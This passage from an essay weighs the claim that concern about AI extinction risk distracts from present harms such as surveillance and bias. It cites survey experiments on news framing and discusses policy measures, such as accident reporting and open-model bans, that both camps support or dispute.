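Even a sound argument can do harm if it takes attention from something more urgent. Richards and his co-authors say that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. They fear that a focus on extinction will leave less time to address mass surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They also think some measures against extinction would conflict with other goals. For example, restrictions on publishing AI models might help contain a rogue system but could make it harder to examine how models work or to prevent monopolies.

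Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found some support for a related complaint. Many of the papers made bold claims with little evidence, and few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They also report that critics made the distraction charge against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm. But a weakness in published papers does not show what the public or governments are neglecting as a result.

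In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how news headlines about AI affect the public's concern about various risks. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, and registered their plans in advance. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about how much each risk concerned them.

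The participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Reading about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments therefore do not support the idea that worrying more about one danger makes people worry less about another.

Survey experiments are weaker evidence about institutions than about individual attitudes. Reading a few headlines is very different from following years of news coverage, and respondents can express concern without giving anything up. Parliaments and research funders have limited time and money, so they could neglect present harms even if voters cared about them as much as before. To test that, researchers would have to track how legislators and funders divided their time and money as warnings about extinction became more common.

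The charge is also less damaging to an argument about limited systems than to one about superintelligence. An AI company that properly isolates its tests protects other companies from break-ins this year, whether or not it also prevents something worse. Requiring companies to report accidents and keeping autonomous AI out of nuclear command would help people who worry about hospitals as well as people who worry about extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that both sides of the wider debate accept, though they had not yet seen the US government take concrete action on them.

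The agreement does not cover every measure, and the value of some still depends on how likely extinction is. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose bans on openly available models, partly because defenders need capable AI too, but someone who feared that a single escaped system could kill everyone might support such a ban despite that drawback. A sealed shelter stocked to outlast a poisoned atmosphere could help people survive a catastrophe, but it would not reduce harms such as biased hiring software.
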